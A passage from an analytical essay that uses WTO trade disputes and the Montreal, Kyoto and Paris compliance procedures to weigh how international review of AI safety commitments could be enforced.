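Some promises are also easier to enforce than others. Under GATT, no ruling against an ordinary tariff failed completely, while three of the ten against anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties did. Hudec and colleagues point out that a tariff is a number, so a breach is easy to see, and that governments can usually change it easily. Spilker (2012) studied 96 cases from the WTO period in *Compliance with WTO Dispute Rulings* and found that governments took longer to comply in disputes over agriculture or trade barriers other than tariffs. Most AI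 commitments resemble the slower group, because a government has to write or rewrite regulations to keep them.

Yildirim (2018), in *Firms' Integration into Value Chains and Compliance with Adverse WTO Panel Rulings*, found that governments complied faster when the disputed measure affected domestic firms with international supply chains, which then pressed for its removal. AI developers that sell abroad might likewise want their government to settle a dispute, but only if the breach was losing them customers.

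### What the comparison can prove

The rates before and after 1995 are easiest to compare using only cases in which a panel or the members found a violation, excluding settlements and abandoned complaints.

| Period | Source | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1979 | Hudec and colleagues | The government corrected the measure at least partly | 100% of 27 rulings |
| 1980–1989 | Hudec and colleagues | The same | 83% of 40 rulings |
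| First ten years of the WTO | Davey | The government complied, even if late | 83% |
| 1995–2015 | Reich | No winner asked to retaliate | About 80% of 141 disputes |

Removing the veto did not visibly raise the rate, but binding rulings may still make a difference, because the disputes also changed. The WTO's rules cover more domestic policy than GATT's did, and Davey considers its cases more challenging. A stronger system with harder cases could produce the same rate as a weaker system with easier ones. The definitions of success also differ, so a gap of a few percentage points would mean little.

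A second difficulty is that compliance rates cover only the breaches that somebody complained about. The least developed countries made up about 22 per cent of the WTO's members in Reich's study but filed only one request for consultations, about 0.17 per cent of the total. In that request, Bangladesh objected to Indian duties on batteries, which India removed after the two governments reached an agreement. The least developed countries' small share of world trade explains part of the gap, but based on that share, they would still be expected to file about three requests.

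Countries with larger economies tend to file more complaints. Reich ranked countries by the size of their economy and by the number of complaints they had filed, and found a correlation of 0.677 between the rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation between complaints and income per person was only 0.411. Israel, a rich country with a fairly small economy, had never filed a complaint.

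Reich offers several reasons why a small country might not bring a complaint. Lawyers are expensive, and its government may not notice a breach or know how to challenge it. It may also depend on aid or trade preferences from the country it would have to accuse. Even if it won, its market might be too small for retaliation to hurt the other country.

Such gaps can make a compliance rate misleading. In a hypothetical set of 100 breaches, 50 harm countries that do not dare to complain, and the offenders correct none of them. The victims of the other 50 complain and win, and the offenders correct 40. The published compliance rate is 80 per cent, although 60 of the 100 breaches continue. An AI review body that acted only on complaints would also miss breaches that nobody complained about. Regular reviews of every member would avoid this problem.

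Selection can also make the system look worse than it is, because governments may settle the easy disputes quietly and take only the hard ones to a panel. Davis argues that pressure from domestic industries leads governments to bring hard cases, and points to WTO disputes over aircraft subsidies, farm support and food safety.

### Comparing disputes with ordinary negotiation

Davis tried to correct for selection by including trade barriers that never became disputes. Each year the US Trade Representative reports on foreign barriers to American exports. Davis used the 1995 to 2004 reports on nine large trading partners and selected the barriers that affected particular industries. Some had led to a WTO complaint, while American officials had only negotiated over the others or monitored them.

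She then looked for signs of progress in the reports. One recorded a 1999 agreement that gradually opened the Canadian market to American magazines. Another said the United States was considering its next steps over European cheese subsidies, and later reports did not mention the dispute.

Davis found that a foreign government was more likely to change its policy when the United States filed a complaint than when the United States only negotiated. The evidence comes from the office that files the complaints, which has a reason to overstate its successes. Davis replies that exporters know whether a trade barrier has been removed and would tell Congress if the office exaggerated.

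The result is hard to apply to other countries. Every complaint in the study came from the United States, whose market is so large that few governments can ignore the threat of losing access to it. The study also compares filing a complaint with negotiating, so it cannot show what a panel without binding powers would have achieved. Davis gives much of the credit to the process, because filing a complaint shows that a government is serious and gives the other government an excuse to compromise. A panel that only makes recommendations could provide some of this too.

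Her most direct evidence for the stronger system is that, in complaints from 1975 to 2012, past disputes made new ones less likely under the WTO but not under GATT. This would fit the idea that binding rulings deter governments from breaking the rules. The number of cases did fall, from an average of about 38 a year in 1995–1999 to about 19 in 2007–2016. But Reich suspects that governments had saved up complaints until the stronger procedure was available. Such a backlog would also produce a rush of cases and then a decline, so the fall is only weak evidence of deterrence.

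## Trade rulings that were never carried out

By most counts, about four in five governments that lose a World Trade Organization (WTO) case eventually comply. The failures matter more for AI, because the United States or the European Union lost the best-known of these cases, and an AI review body would also have to deal with large powers. The four rulings below were never carried out, for different reasons.

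### Antigua and online gambling

In the late 1990s Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of about 70,000 people, built up an online gambling industry. By 2001 it employed 1,900 people, more than any other industry except tourism, according to *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009). Many of the customers were American. From 1998, US prosecutors charged people who ran such sites from abroad, using a 1961 law against taking bets by wire.

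Antigua complained to the WTO in March 2003 about US restrictions on online gambling. In 1994 the United States had promised to open its market for "other recreational services (except sporting)". American officials said they had never meant to include gambling, and the first online casino opened only in 1995. The panel had some sympathy, but decided that the text of a promise determines what it covers, regardless of what one party intended. The Appellate Body largely agreed in April 2005. It accepted that a country may restrict gambling to protect public morals, but objected that the United States was letting American companies take online bets on horse races.

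The United States had until 3 April 2006 to comply. It changed nothing and reported that its existing laws already complied. A second panel rejected this claim in March 2007. Two months later, the United States began to withdraw its original promise, which the WTO's services agreement permits if the country compensates members that lose from the withdrawal. It settled with Australia, Canada, the EU and Japan by promising to keep other markets open, such as warehousing and technical testing, but did not settle with Antigua.

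Antigua then asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, while the United States put the damage at $500,000. The arbitrators began with two estimates of the industry's yearly losses, $304 million and $196 million. Antigua was also losing business to other gambling centres, so they reduced the estimates to $164 million and $128 million. They then counted only horse racing, about 11 per cent of all gambling, reasoning that the United States could have complied by opening that market alone. After an allowance for growth, the estimates came to $23 million and $18 million. The arbitrators averaged them and, in December 2007, limited retaliation to $21 million a year.

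Antigua may retaliate by no longer protecting American copyrights, patents and trademarks, up to a limit of $21 million a year. WTO rules do not provide for monetary payments. The Jamaica Observer reported that the American ambassador to the WTO, Dennis Shea, made this point in 2018, and he was right. But press reports, such as Antigua News' *Antigua and Barbuda Urges Swift Resolution* (2023), often describe the sum as compensation that the United States refuses to pay.

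Antigua obtained formal permission to retaliate only in January 2013, and it had not used it by June 2014, according to New (2014), in *Bark But No Bite*. Nor has it done so since. Wohl's article explains why the permission is worth so little:

- Tariffs would hurt Antigua more than the United States, which supplied about 49 per cent of Antigua's imports but sold it less than 0.02 per cent of American exports.
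- To use the full $21 million at home, Antiguans would have to buy about $300 worth of unlicensed American goods per person every year. Other WTO members must still respect the rights, so Antigua could export very little.
- Nobody has a reliable way to value the intellectual property in a film or a drug, so the United States could challenge any figure.
- The United States could withdraw Antigua's trade preferences, and foreign investors might worry about their own patents.

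About a third of Antigua's tourists also came from the United States, and a government in that position has reason to avoid a quarrel.

Antigua's lawyer, Mark Mendel, said he heard more from American negotiators in the two weeks after Antigua received the permission than in the previous ten years, Infojustice reported. Antigua later threatened to suspend American copyrights by the end of the year but did not do so. By 2017 it claimed about $200 million, while the United States had offered about $2 million, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2017). American officials say they made repeated offers and that Antigua's demands were extreme.

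In January 2025 a senior Antiguan official said a settlement might take another generation. At the time, officials put the total owed at about $500 million, according to Caribbean Life's *Antigua says the US will never repay it*, although 17 years at the authorised rate would come to $357 million. The United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026, according to Wilkinson (2026), *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*. The US Trade Representative's chronology, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, lists the case as "Pending".

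### Brazil and American cotton

Brazil could threaten to restrict access to a much larger market. In 2002 it complained about American subsidies that encouraged farmers to grow more cotton and pushed down the world price. It won, and the Appellate Body upheld most of the ruling in March 2005. Congress repealed one subsidy programme the next year but kept the largest ones, and Brazil won again in 2008.

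Wohl recounts that Brazil asked to impose $2.3 billion a year in retaliation, plus a one-time $350 million. In August 2009 the arbitrators allowed $147.3 million a year plus an amount that varied with American export credit guarantees. Brazil calculated the total for 2010 at about $830 million. For retaliation above a certain threshold, Brazil could also suspend intellectual property rights. This let it threaten drug companies and film studios, which had no interest in cotton but had influence in Washington.

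In March 2010 Brazil published a list of about a hundred American products, including cars and wheat, that would face higher tariffs from 7 April. The United States began to make concessions just before the deadline. Under an agreement that June, Brazil suspended its retaliation and the United States began paying $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. It supported the Brazilian growers for the next three years while still subsidizing its own.

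The payments stopped in autumn 2013. In February 2014, almost nine years after the first ruling took effect, Congress replaced the main cotton subsidies with an insurance programme. That October, Brazil gave up its right to retaliate in return for a final $300 million. Brazil's threat to retaliate had led to payments within months, but Congress changed the law only when it next rewrote American farm policy.

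Growers in Benin and Chad had suffered from the same low prices, and their governments had taken part in the case as third parties. The 2010 agreement gave those governments no right to payment, and the subsidies continued. Paying the government that complained can settle a dispute even if the policy continues to harm other countries.

### Europe and hormone-treated beef

Since 1989 the European Union and its predecessor have banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada, where farmers commonly use the hormones, complained to the World Trade Organization in 1996. Two years later the WTO's Appellate Body found that the Europeans had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU missed the May 1999 deadline to comply, and arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate by $116.8 million a year and Canada by 11.3 million Canadian dollars.

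The United States imposed 100 per cent duties on goods such as Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard. In theory the producers would press their governments to lift the ban, but some blamed the United States instead. José Bové, a sheep farmer from the Roquefort region, became famous in France after he and other protesters dismantled a half-built McDonald's.

European consumers strongly opposed hormones in beef, and the recent mad cow crisis had made politicians wary of relaxing any rule on meat. The EU commissioned new studies and in 2003 passed a law that kept the ban with a new scientific justification. The United States did not accept the law, and in 2008 the Appellate Body could not determine whether it complied.

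The United States and the EU settled in 2009. The EU kept its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle but opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, which gave American ranchers who did not use hormones a market. By 2011 the United States had ended its retaliatory duties. Voters who wanted the ban found ten years of duties on cheese and mustard tolerable.

### How one member closed the appeal court

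The Appellate Body should have seven members, who serve four-year terms, and it needs three to hear a case. WTO members appoint them by consensus, so any government can block an appointment. The United States refused a second term to a South Korean member in 2016 and blocked all appointments from 2017. Two of the last three members left when their terms ended on 10 December 2019, and the third left a year later.

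On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body, and the United States refused. This was the 102nd attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). American officials say the Appellate Body invented obligations that governments had never accepted, and they have listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. They noted in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) that these concerns have persisted across administrations.

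The complaint about overreach deserves an answer, since governments will hesitate to join a tribunal that expands its own powers. But the WTO's rules also require members to fill vacancies as they arise. The United States is withholding its consent to appointments to win an argument about how the court should work, and no appeal court remains to decide whether it may do so.

WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. Until they adopt it, the ruling is not binding, the losing government has no deadline to comply, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Because the appeals court has no judges, the loser can block a ruling by filing an appeal that nobody can hear, which is known as an appeal into the void. This largely restores the veto that governments gave up in 1995. More than twenty panel reports have become stuck in this way, including those already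 awaiting appeal when the court stopped work.

### China and the American tax credits

The clearest recent example is the dispute over the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, which gives clean-energy projects a larger tax credit if they use enough American steel and components. China complained in March 2024 that this discriminated against imports. On 30 January 2026, a panel found that the bonus credits broke WTO agreements on goods, investment measures and subsidies (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*).

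The United States appealed on 24 February. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that at the same meeting it blocked, for the 95th time, the proposal to fill the Appellate Body. American officials called the ruling a missed opportunity to deal with China's own industrial policies, but with no working Appellate Body they did not have to persuade anyone. The WTO has set no deadline, and China has no authorised amount of retaliation, because arbitrators would calculate one only after the report took effect.

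Congress had already voted in July 2025, for domestic reasons, to phase out many of the law's energy credits early. If the disputed bonuses disappear with them, a dataset that counts a measure's expiry as compliance could record this case as a success.

Brazil could not count on repeating its cotton victory today. In November 2026 it asked for a panel on additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. The United States could block only the first request, so Brazil can get its panel, but the United States could then stall the panel's ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is unable to hear cases. Other governments have made such appeals. In November 2025 both Indonesia and the EU appealed a ruling on European steel duties, although the EU had repeatedly asked Indonesia to accept arbitration instead.

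### What the interim arrangement repairs

In 2020 a group of members including Brazil, China and the EU created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They promised to settle appeals in their disputes with each other by arbitration. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal and aim to finish within 90 days. The award is binding, and the winner can retaliate under the usual procedure. More than fifty members have joined, counting each EU country separately.

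The MPIA closes the loophole between its members. In December 2022, arbitrators in its first case upheld most of a ruling against Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. But the MPIA cannot make the loser comply, and the EU later complained that Colombia had not done enough. China also could not use the MPIA in the dispute over the tax credits because the United States, unlike China, is not a member.

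A 2021 law lets the EU impose trade penalties on a country that loses a case before a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases, and refuses arbitration. This puts pressure on weaker economies, but using it against the United States would carry the same risk of escalation as any other trade war.

Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a myth that the system is not functioning. In October 2026 she urged Indonesia to join the MPIA, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Governments still use the panels. China and Türkiye have postponed adopting a July 2026 report on electric vehicles while they look for a settlement. But members have filed only 55 new cases since the court closed, about eight a year, which is roughly half the rate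 of the decade to 2016. The threat of a binding ruling has lost much of its value, though trade disputes may have declined for other reasons too.

Wider reform has stalled. In July 2026 the EU said that the conditions for resuming talks had not improved, according to *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Members have since held information sessions, including one in October on making panel reports final without an appeal.

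### Why the losing governments held out

One way to compare the penalties is to divide each year's authorised retaliation by the population of the losing side.

| Dispute | Retaliation allowed per year | Amount per resident of the losing side | What the losing side did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | $21 million | 7 cents | Kept its laws |
| Hormone-treated beef | $116.8 million for the United States | 31 cents | Kept its ban |
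| Cotton | About $830 million in 2010 | $2.70 | Paid within months, reformed after four years |
| Tax credits | None | None | Appealed into the void |

Only the largest penalty brought payment. The arbitrators in the gambling case limited retaliation to Antigua's loss, as the rules require, and a country of 70,000 people can lose only a small amount. The penalty would have been small even if Antigua had been able to use all of it. Deterrence depends on what the violator gains, which the arbitrators did not measure.

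Unequal power is a separate problem, because a weaker country may not dare to use the penalty it wins. Brazil could choose goods whose American producers would complain, while Antigua had only measures that would harm itself or might provoke the United States. Small countries do sometimes succeed. In a dispute over bananas, Ecuador won permission to suspend $202 million a year of European intellectual property rights, and it obtained many of its core demands in a 2001 settlement without using that permission, according to Wohl. European spirits producers had lobbied for a deal, but the United States was also putting pressure on Europe by retaliating over the same banana rules.

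Domestic politics mattered most in the beef case and also slowed reform of the cotton subsidies. Trade negotiators can promise to comply, but they usually need a legislature to change the law, and its members answer to farmers or consumers. A ruling can still work despite this pressure. President George W. Bush withdrew steel tariffs under threat of European retaliation, although he had strong domestic reasons to keep them. Domestic pressure seems to prevail when the threat from abroad is small, late or aimed at people who cannot change the policy.

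Delay made the other problems worse. Antigua received permission to retaliate almost ten years after it complained, by which time its industry had lost years of business. The WTO requires losing governments to keep submitting progress reports, but these can become a formality. In July 2026, the United States was still submitting reports on a copyright case it lost in 2000, and the latest was addendum number 247. The EU thanked the United States and said it would like to resolve the matter as soon as possible.

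Unlike the other causes, the control of appointments protects any losing government that is willing to appeal, even a small one with a weak case. This protection takes effect before anyone has calculated a penalty, so a better formula for retaliation would not help China in the tax credit dispute.

All four cases are failures or partial failures, so they cannot show how often each cause keeps a ruling from being carried out. They do suggest that a single reform is unlikely to be enough. A fast procedure with small penalties would not have changed European policy on beef, and a large penalty does not help if the losing party can stop the ruling from taking effect.

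### Where the comparison with AI fails

Arbitrators in a trade dispute can usually work out how much the injured country lost. In the gambling case, one government's estimate was 6,800 times the other's, but the arbitrators had revenue figures and staff numbers to narrow the gap. The harm from a broken AI safety commitment is often only a risk. Suppose a government lets a company skip a test, which raises the chance of an accident that would cost other countries $1 trillion. If one expert puts the added chance at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, their estimates of the expected loss are $1 billion and $1 million, and there are no past accidents of that kind to check them against. Losses from smaller accidents are easier to measure. For example, a company can add up the cost of repairs after an AI agent breaks into its network.

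Trade harm is also easier to reverse than AI harm, although many of the jobs in Antigua did not come back. Some AI harm can be reversed, since a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. But once anyone has published or stolen the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall every copy.

Trade and AI safety commitments differ most in how retaliation works. In trade, the injured country withdraws a benefit it had promised the violator. If the United States broke a promise to test frontier models, Canada could respond in kind only by dropping its own tests. American companies would lose nothing, and people in Canada and elsewhere would face a second source of danger. The threat would have some force between the United States and China, because each would fear falling behind if the other stopped restraining its companies. But carrying it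 out would restart the race the commitment was meant to prevent.

A penalty for breaking an AI commitment would therefore have to come from another field, such as access to chips, markets or research funds. The cotton case is a useful precedent, because Brazil threatened industries unrelated to cotton. But a country that lost market access over AI could complain to the WTO that the restriction was illegal, and the states imposing it might invoke the WTO's security exception. The United States wants each government to be the sole judge of when that exception applies, as Naidu notes with concern. If other members accepted this view, a coalition could use it to defend penalties over AI, but any government could also use it to excuse ordinary protectionism.

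The beef dispute is also an awkward precedent because the EU was defying a ruling to keep a safety rule its citizens wanted, and the WTO's demand for scientific proof worked against caution. An AI review body would normally face the opposite problem, a government that took too little care. It would need to avoid the WTO's position by letting states go beyond their commitments without having to prove that the extra caution is necessary.

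### What still applies

The problem with appointments could arise in any field. If reviewers need the consent of every state, one state can empty the review body by blocking appointments, whether the body is a court or a panel that only makes recommendations. Known remedies include letting reviewers stay until their successors take office, or making a finding final when no appeal body can hear the case. But these remedies remove one way for governments to restrain reviewers who exceed their powers. Without another, such as the power to set a finding aside by a large majority vote, governments may refuse to join.

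The formula for penalties needs more change, because a cap at the victim's proven loss suits AI risks poorly. States would do better to agree in advance on consequences for particular breaches. They would also have to act together. In December 2023, Bangladesh, China, India, Nigeria, South Africa and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states urged a settlement of the gambling dispute, according to Antigua News. But they could not penalize the United States themselves, because WTO rules allowed only Antigua to retaliate.

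An AI review body should also be more suspicious of private settlements than the WTO is. The United States could reasonably pay Brazil to accept a delay in reforming US cotton subsidies, at least from the two countries' own point of view. But if a government paid one neighbour to drop a complaint about an untested model, every other country would remain exposed to the model's risks. The complaint should stay open until the government has changed its conduct, whatever the two parties agree.

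The gambling case also shows how the wording of a commitment can become outdated. American negotiators made a promise in 1994 about a market that technology then transformed, and their successors felt no obligation to honour the result. This will happen much faster with AI commitments. A state that promises to test "frontier models" may find after two years that the phrase covers systems it never had in mind or leaves out the ones that matter. Reviewers could ask states to clarify such terms before anyone is accused of a breach, while a government can still do so without appearing to escape a ruling.

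## Whether recommendations change what states do in other fields

Antigua won a binding ruling against the United States and has never collected anything. A panel that can only make recommendations has even less power, so its supporters need evidence that governments have changed their conduct on advice. Review bodies for labour rights, the ozone layer, climate change and money laundering provide some evidence, but the effect of their recommendations is hard to isolate because governments usually had another reason to act, such as an election promise, a grant or pressure from worried banks.

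### Korea's trade unions

When the European Union and South Korea began applying their trade agreement in 2011, Korea had ratified only four of the eight fundamental conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. It had not ratified Conventions 87 and 98, on freedom of association and collective bargaining, or Conventions 29 and 105, on forced labour. In the agreement, Korea promised to respect freedom of association and to make "continued and sustained efforts" towards ratification.

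From 2014, an EU advisory group of unions, employers and other organisations urged the European Commission to start a formal complaint against South Korea, but the Commission preferred quiet talks. President Park Geun-hye's government answered that it was researching how to adapt its laws. *Sanctioning Capacity in Trade and Sustainability Chapters in EU Trade Agreements* (García, 2022) recounts that the Commission complained formally only in December 2018. By then Park had lost office over corruption charges, and her successor, Moon Jae-in, had promised labour reform but was meeting resistance from parliament and big business.

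The case went to a panel of three experts. The EU and Korea each chose one, and those two chose the chair, the Australian academic Jill Murray. Both governments had to make their "best efforts" to accommodate the panel's recommendations, but the recommendations were not binding, and the EU could not withdraw tariff concessions if Korea ignored them, according to IISD's *The “‘trade-related” conundrum of the EU–Korea FTA Expert Panel*.

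The panel reported on 20 January 2021 and upheld three of the EU's four complaints about Korea's trade union law. The law's definition of a worker left out people who were self-employed, dismissed or unemployed. A union that admitted such people could not get legal recognition, and unions could elect officials only from among their members. The panel rejected the fourth complaint, about how Korea certified new unions. It also rejected the claim that Korea had done too little to ratify the conventions, calling its efforts "less-than-optimal" but enough to meet the promise it had made.

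Three months later, on 20 April, Korea ratified Conventions 29, 87 and 98, as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Republic of Korea, announced in *Ratification of Three Fundamental ILO Conventions Marked in Virtual Ceremony with ILO* (2021). The timing of Korea's reforms makes it harder to credit the panel with a quick success. Parliament had already amended the union law in December 2020, and the panel had considered the law only as it stood on 25 November. The journalist Moon Chaeseok reports in *Expert Panel* that, according to the Labour Ministry, the amendments had dealt with two of the three recommendations before the panel made them. The EU had also lost its claim on ratification, the best-known result of the case.

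The report therefore cannot explain the new law, although anticipation of the report might. In June 2020 The Asia Business Daily's *Re-promotion of the Three Labor Laws for Ratification of ILO Core Conventions* described EU pressure under the trade agreement as speeding up the amendments. The next month the prime minister, Chung Sye-kyun, told parliament that ratification could wait no longer because the EU had sent the matter to a panel. Jeon's *Jung Sye-kyun* reports that he warned that retaliation outside trade would badly damage the country's reputation. Part of the panel's influence therefore came from fear of retaliation, although the panel had no power to authorise any.

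The strongest rival explanation is the change of president. Korean and international unions had brought 16 complaints to the ILO since 1992. The ILO can also only recommend, and Park's government did not act on its reports. García doubts that Park would have acted on the panel's report either. In her account, Moon's government already wanted the reforms and used the outside pressure against its opponents at home, much as Chayes and Chayes would expect.

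The EU and Korea disagreed about whether the process had influenced Korea. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU trade commissioner, said the panel process had "led to concrete actions by Korea", according to EU Reporter. Korea maintained that its earlier progress towards ratification had nothing to do with the EU's consultations. Both sides had an interest in their own account. The Commission was defending a policy of not using sanctions, and a Korean government has little to gain from appearing to change its laws on foreign orders.

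The Commission may also have chosen a case it could win. Nissen (2022), in *Not That Assertive*, compared the Commission's early complaints with those it brought to the panel and found that it had dropped the ones about collective bargaining and the right to strike. The Commission also avoided mentioning factory workers at exporters such as Samsung and Hyundai, the most politically sensitive group, and used drivers and teachers as examples instead.

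Korea has still not ratified Convention 105, which bans forced labour as a punishment for political views or for striking. It was one of nine ILO members outside the convention in November 2026, according to Pressian's *ILO 협약 비준, 아프리카 평균에도 못 미치는 대한민국* (2026). Agence Europe reported that the convention would conflict with Korean law on prison labour. The government has also cited the division of the peninsula, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deposit of Ratification Instruments for Three Core ILO Conventions*. In 2021 it offered a research project on the necessary legal changes, as Park's government used to do for the other three conventions.

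The European Economic and Social Committee's *Civil Society Forum Part I & Workshop* (2025) shows that European and Korean groups were still discussing progress on the recommendations in September 2025, with an ILO official present. Such discussions keep attention on the recommendations, but they also mean that some of the work was unfinished more than four years after the report.

The Korean case gives some support to the idea that a panel without penalties can review more of a state's conduct. In an earlier dispute between the United States and Guatemala, under an agreement that allowed penalties, the panel required proof that labour violations had affected trade, and the United States lost. The Korean panel required no such proof, but the two agreements were worded differently, which explains much of the contrast.

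European trade unions drew the opposite lesson in ETUC's *Korea trade breach shows need for EU sanctions over labour violations*. *The Future of Trade Agreement Dispute Settlement Provisions* (Claussen, Elsig and Polanco, 2025) reports that in 2022 the Commission moved towards treating labour and environmental promises more like commercial ones in disputes, beginning with its agreement with New Zealand. The EU wanted stronger measures available even after its one success with recommendations.

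### Russia's ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee has far more experience, and many later environmental treaties copied its non-compliance procedure. The parties elect ten governments to the Committee for two-year terms, two from each of five world regions. The Committee examines the annual figures every party must report on the chemicals it makes, imports and exports. A government can report itself or complain about another, and the secretariat can also raise a case.

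The Committee looks for an amicable solution and recommends it to the annual Meeting of the Parties, which decides. The Meeting can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of a country's rights under the treaty, including rights related to trade in the chemicals. Governments know that the Committee's advice can lead to a penalty.

The Committee's hardest early case was Russia. Industrial countries had to stop producing and using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 1 January 1996, except for a few essential uses. In May 1995 Russia and four other formerly communist countries warned the other parties that they would miss the date and asked for more time, hoping for a political concession. The Committee instead treated the warning as a report of non-compliance and began asking for production figures, a timetable for closing down production and information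 on where the chemicals were going.

That December the Meeting of the Parties adopted a decision on Russia despite Russia's objection. The decision recommended foreign aid for the phase-out, but tied the aid to better reporting and continued dealings with the Committee. It also restricted where Russia could export the chemicals, so that aid would not support a supplier to the rest of the world. Russian officials particularly disliked the trade restrictions, but they kept answering questions, and the information they provided improved.

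The aid came mainly from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects in poorer countries. The GEF checked whether Russia was cooperating with the Committee before releasing money. This gave the Committee, which had no budget, influence over tens of millions of dollars. The World Bank then organised a separate fund, financed by several governments, to pay Russian factories to stop production. The factories closed by the end of 2000, almost five years after the deadline.

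David Victor, an American political scientist, studied these cases in *The Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (1998) and gave the conditional funding much of the credit for Russia's cooperation. This is plausible, because Russia already understood its obligation but needed money for new refrigeration plants.

Part of the fall has other explanations. Russian industry shrank drastically in the 1990s, and CFC production had already dropped far before any aid arrived. Substitutes were on sale, and manufacturers elsewhere were abandoning the old technology. The Committee gave donors a common judgment on whether Russia's figures and plans were good enough. The money might also have worked without the Committee, but donors would then have had to decide this for themselves, and Russia could have played one donor off against another.

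Russia produced the chemicals because it lacked the money to stop, and continuing gave it no lead over a rival. Paying such a government to comply is easier than paying one that believes its breach will bring wealth or military power.

The procedure depends heavily on what governments report. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American atmospheric scientist, and his colleagues showed in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that somebody was releasing CFC-11, which countries had reported phasing out years before. The Committee had missed this because the official figures showed no problem. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. After these outside measurements, the Chinese government inspected factories and made arrests, and by 2019 the emissions had fallen sharply. China acted without facing a formal penalty, although other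 parties were watching and Chinese law already banned the production.

### Kyoto's penalty and the Paris committee

Climate negotiators have tried both approaches. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. The protocol's Compliance Committee had one branch to give advice and another to enforce the limits. The enforcement branch had ten members, who served in a personal capacity. Its decisions needed the support of three-quarters of the members, including a majority of those from countries with targets and a majority of the rest.

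If a country exceeded its limit, the branch had to declare it in breach and deduct 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period. The extra 30 per cent worked like interest on a loan and was meant to stop governments from putting off their cuts. The country also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance and would lose the right to sell emission allowances.

The deduction was weak because it applied to a second period whose targets governments still had to negotiate. A country facing a deduction could ask for a looser target to make up for it, or refuse a new target. The Protocol also required an amendment before any penalty could be legally binding, and the parties never adopted one.

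Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, saying that complying would mean buying about C$14 billion of foreign allowances. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first commitment period ended. The protocol's enforcement branch could judge whether Canada had met its target only after the final accounts were in, so it never ruled on the question.

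The penalty may have given Canada one more reason to leave, but it was probably not the main one. The Conservative government had opposed Kyoto for years, Alberta's oil industry was growing, and the United States, Canada's largest trading partner, had never ratified the treaty. Kent also complained that Kyoto did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. A panel that could only make recommendations would hardly have persuaded that government to make deep cuts. But it might have kept Canada in the treaty, where a later government could have followed the panel's advice.

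The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch had more success with smaller requests. Between 2008 and 2011 it suspended Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania from emissions trading because of faults in how they measured or reported their emissions. The branch asked for specific corrections that a ministry could make without closing a power station, and all five countries made them and regained their trading rights within a year. Each month of suspension could cost Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine money, because they had spare allowances to sell.

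Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (2016) that all 36 countries that stayed in the system complied. Nine of them emitted more than their limits and made up the difference with allowances and credits from abroad. But the collapse of heavy industry had put the former communist countries far below their limits before the treaty took effect, and the financial crisis of 2008 helped several others comply. Downs and colleagues warned about this pattern, in which states comply for reasons other than the treaty.

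The Paris Agreement of 2015 abandoned penalties. Each government writes its own climate plan and submits a new one every five years. A committee of twelve experts promotes compliance, and the Agreement requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Two members come from each of the UN's five regions, one from the small island states and one from the least developed countries.

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can open a case without a government's consent only over procedural failures, such as a missing climate plan, a missing progress report or a rich country's missing report on climate finance. It needs the government's consent to consider reports that depart seriously and repeatedly from the required format. It can then talk with the government, help it find money or advice, recommend an action plan, or publish a finding of fact. It cannot say that a plan is too weak or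 that a country has missed its own emissions target.

The committee accordingly spent its first years on rules of procedure, and its cases since then have concerned governments that failed to submit required documents. When new climate plans fell due in February 2025, only 13 of 195 parties had submitted one. More than a hundred had done so by the end of that November's climate summit in Brazil, but the summit gave governments a stronger reason to submit than the prospect of a letter from the committee.

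The United States was among the 13 governments that submitted their climate plans by the Paris Agreement deadline. President Joe Biden's administration submitted the plan in December 2024, and a month later President Donald Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the Agreement. The United States still did better than most countries on timely submission, which is the measure the committee is allowed to use.

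The committee can't fairly be blamed for rising emissions, which governments deliberately kept outside its mandate. In Paris, governments removed the penalties but also restricted the questions the committee could consider. Its record shows that removing penalties doesn't by itself produce searching advice.

### The money-laundering lists

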